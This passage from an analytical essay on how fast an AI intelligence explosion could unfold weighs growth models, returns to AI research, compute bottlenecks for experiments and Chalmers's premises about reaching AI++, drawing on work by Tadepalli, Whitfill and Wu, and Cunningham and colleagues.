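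None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing longer programs, or may still have to wait for the same training run. OpenAI's figure rose so steeply because it started low. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have been 1 percent or less six months earlier. The increase shows that OpenAI now finds AI worth paying for in research, but not whether the research has sped up by much.

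The productivity figures are the most relevant to the speed of takeoff but the least reliable, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. A controlled study in 2025 found that AI slowed down the experienced programmers it tested.

A direct measure of acceleration would also be hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Inputs growing this fast can produce very rapid progress without any self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the general point that progress can be rapid even when each improvement has less effect on the next development cycle than on the current one. So fast progress in 2026 isn't evidence that an explosion has started. The important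 question is how much of the progress would continue if the laboratories stopped hiring and buying chips, and they haven't published enough data to answer it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems for research.

Forecasts, too, can cover capability without covering speed. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Like Good's passage, his forecast includes no generation time. A METR survey in August 2025 did cover speed. Experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and forecasters with strong records 8 percent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. Tripling *k* would cut all the times in the growth model to a third.

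### Better researchers or more of them

In the simple model, *S* stands for everything that makes software useful in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

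His formulas show why an explosion needs both. Suppose efficiency becomes unlimited, so a laboratory can run as many AI researchers as it likes, but people still have to do the remaining tasks. With the value Tadepalli uses for how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, the laboratory's research capacity can rise only so far:

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most that research capacity can rise |
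|---|---|
| Half | 6 times |
| Nine tenths | 370 times |
| 99 percent | 130,000 times |

If AI can do every task but the laboratory has only enough computing power to match its human staff, its research capacity at most doubles, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability progress and to efficiency progress, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. For capability he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled every four to seven months. Combining that trend with data on how long tasks take people, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws values at random from the uncertain ranges, an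 explosion occurs 49 percent of the time.

It would be easy to read that as an even chance of a fast takeoff. But most of the difference in time comes from how far the returns are from 1, as the growth model shows if efficiency is what limits progress, researchers never duplicate work and software starts by doubling in two years:

| Efficiency returns | Explosion? | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
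| 0.45 | No | About 650 years |
| 0.93 | No | 16 years |
| 1.07 | Yes | 11 years |
| 2.52 | Yes | 4.5 years |

Tadepalli's central estimate is just high enough to imply an explosion. If he has slightly overestimated the returns, there is no explosion and the hundredfold gain takes about four years longer, a difference that would hardly matter to a government planning for it. If the true value is near the bottom of his interval, the gain takes centuries. The width of the interval is therefore more informative about the length of the takeoff than the 49 percent is.

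Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that settling this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while settling all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of his draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

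### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli leaves out a bottleneck that could lower his 49 percent. AI researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them, and his model includes only the computing power for thinking. A fixed supply of chips matters less if better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, a million additional researchers would have to wait for chips to test theirs.

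*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. The elasticity is above 1 if the two can largely replace each other and below 1 if each is of limited use without the other. Company data can be used to estimate it because a company that can replace researchers with chips will do so when wages rise relative to the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, drawn from figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

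Whitfill and Wu's first version gave 2.58. Their second gave −0.10, after accounting for the growing size of the leading models, which means that experiments close to the frontier need more computing power each year. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support an explosion in the first version and nearly rule it out in the second, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right.

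The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both of their estimates could be wrong if it changed a lot over the decade.

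Progress continues even in their pessimistic version. With a fixed supply of chips, research effort rises to a limit, and software keeps improving at a falling percentage rate. This would count against an explosion in software alone, but not against eventual superintelligence. The supply of chips also isn't fixed over decades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is what Cunningham and colleagues and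 Tadepalli are trying to predict.

### How far a hundredfold gain goes

Chalmers suggested a hundredfold gain as an example of the distance to AI++, and later discussions have kept using that figure. It is far too small for the quantities that economists measure. The computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of how fast training efficiency is now improving range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale and on which parts of training they include. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between two and eleven years without any acceleration.

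According to the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying efficiency by 100 adds about 30 points on the capabilities index. That is a little less than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which few people would consider as large as the difference between a mouse and a human.

Nobody knows how many points AI++ would need. Suppose it is 150, which means multiplying efficiency by about ten billion. Starting from a threefold improvement each year:

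| Gain in efficiency | a = 0.3 | a = 0 | a = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold (30 points) | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 9 years |
| Ten-billionfold (150 points) | 3 years | 21 years | About 3,000 years |

The sign of *a* changes the answer by a few years over the short distance, but over the long one it separates a three-year takeoff from one that would take longer than most civilisations have lasted. Chalmers's premise 3 is true in the first two columns of the bottom row and false in the third, though AI++ still arrives in all three if there is no ceiling. The disagreement over whether the returns to research are above or below 1 may therefore be important or trivial, depending on how far away people think AI++ is.

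Whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" also depends on which quantity is measured. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will grow as laboratories add more agents and computing power, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. If efficiency rises in a straight line, *a* is −1, and a hundredfold gain takes 90 years from an initial growth rate of threefold a year. If the index rises in a straight line, efficiency is growing exponentially, and the same gain takes about four years.

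Faster progress in AI research may also not carry over to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. A machine can quickly check its own results when improving algorithms, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. Progress could speed up only on such tasks, which would be a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

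The feedback could also run out within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, during which the measured feedback could temporarily be above the threshold.

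### Has premise 2's clock started?

The interval in premise 2 begins with the first system as intelligent as an average human, which Chalmers didn't expect before about 2040. Someone who thinks such a system already exists must conclude that he was too cautious about premise 1, and can start testing premise 2 now. On the loosest reading of "within decades", an interval that began in 2026 could last until about 2116.

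Chalmers treated intelligence as a single level that a system reaches, but the abilities of current systems are very uneven. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but passed few tests of complex debugging. An average person would do badly at both. Other research they cite found that AI systems attempting research on their own were weak in judgement and in carrying out their plans, but an average person would not do much better at this either. If the comparison covers only tasks like these, the case that AI has arrived is quite strong. The case is weaker if the comparison includes learning an unfamiliar job over several months, which average people do all the time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research agents may remain less effective at making the breakthroughs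 that would let models learn efficiently in new environments.

The choice of standard changes the length of the interval as well as its start. Here are invented dates for two abilities:

| Ability | Reaches the average human | Passes the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2024 | 2029 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 2040 | 2055 |

If programming is the standard, AI+ follows AI after five years. If a system has to manage both, the interval is 15 years and starts in 2040. It is easy to mix the two standards by dating AI from when machines match people at programming, but AI+ from when they beat everyone at everything. That gives an interval of 31 years, about twice as long as applying the stricter standard throughout, even though the machines develop the same abilities at the same times. All three intervals fit "within decades", but only the five-year interval could count as a step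 in a fast takeoff.

The growth models don't depend on when the interval starts. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, feedback can become self-amplifying without AI reaching any particular level of capability. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. So self-sustaining acceleration could begin before any system counts as AI by the strict standard, and machines would then already be improving quickly when the interval started. It could also begin decades later, or never, and premise 2 would still be true if ordinary research by people and machines reached AI+ in time.
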